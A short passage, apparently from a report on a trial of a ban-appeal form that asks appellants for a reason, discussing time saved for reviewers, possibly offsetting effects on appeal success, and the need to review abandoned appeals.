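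The trial suggests that asking for a reason can save reviewers' time without reducing the number of successful appeals. But the form may still have deterred some people with a good case while helping others win by giving moderators useful information, and the two effects could have cancelled out. To find out, researchers would have to review the bans of the people who abandoned the form.
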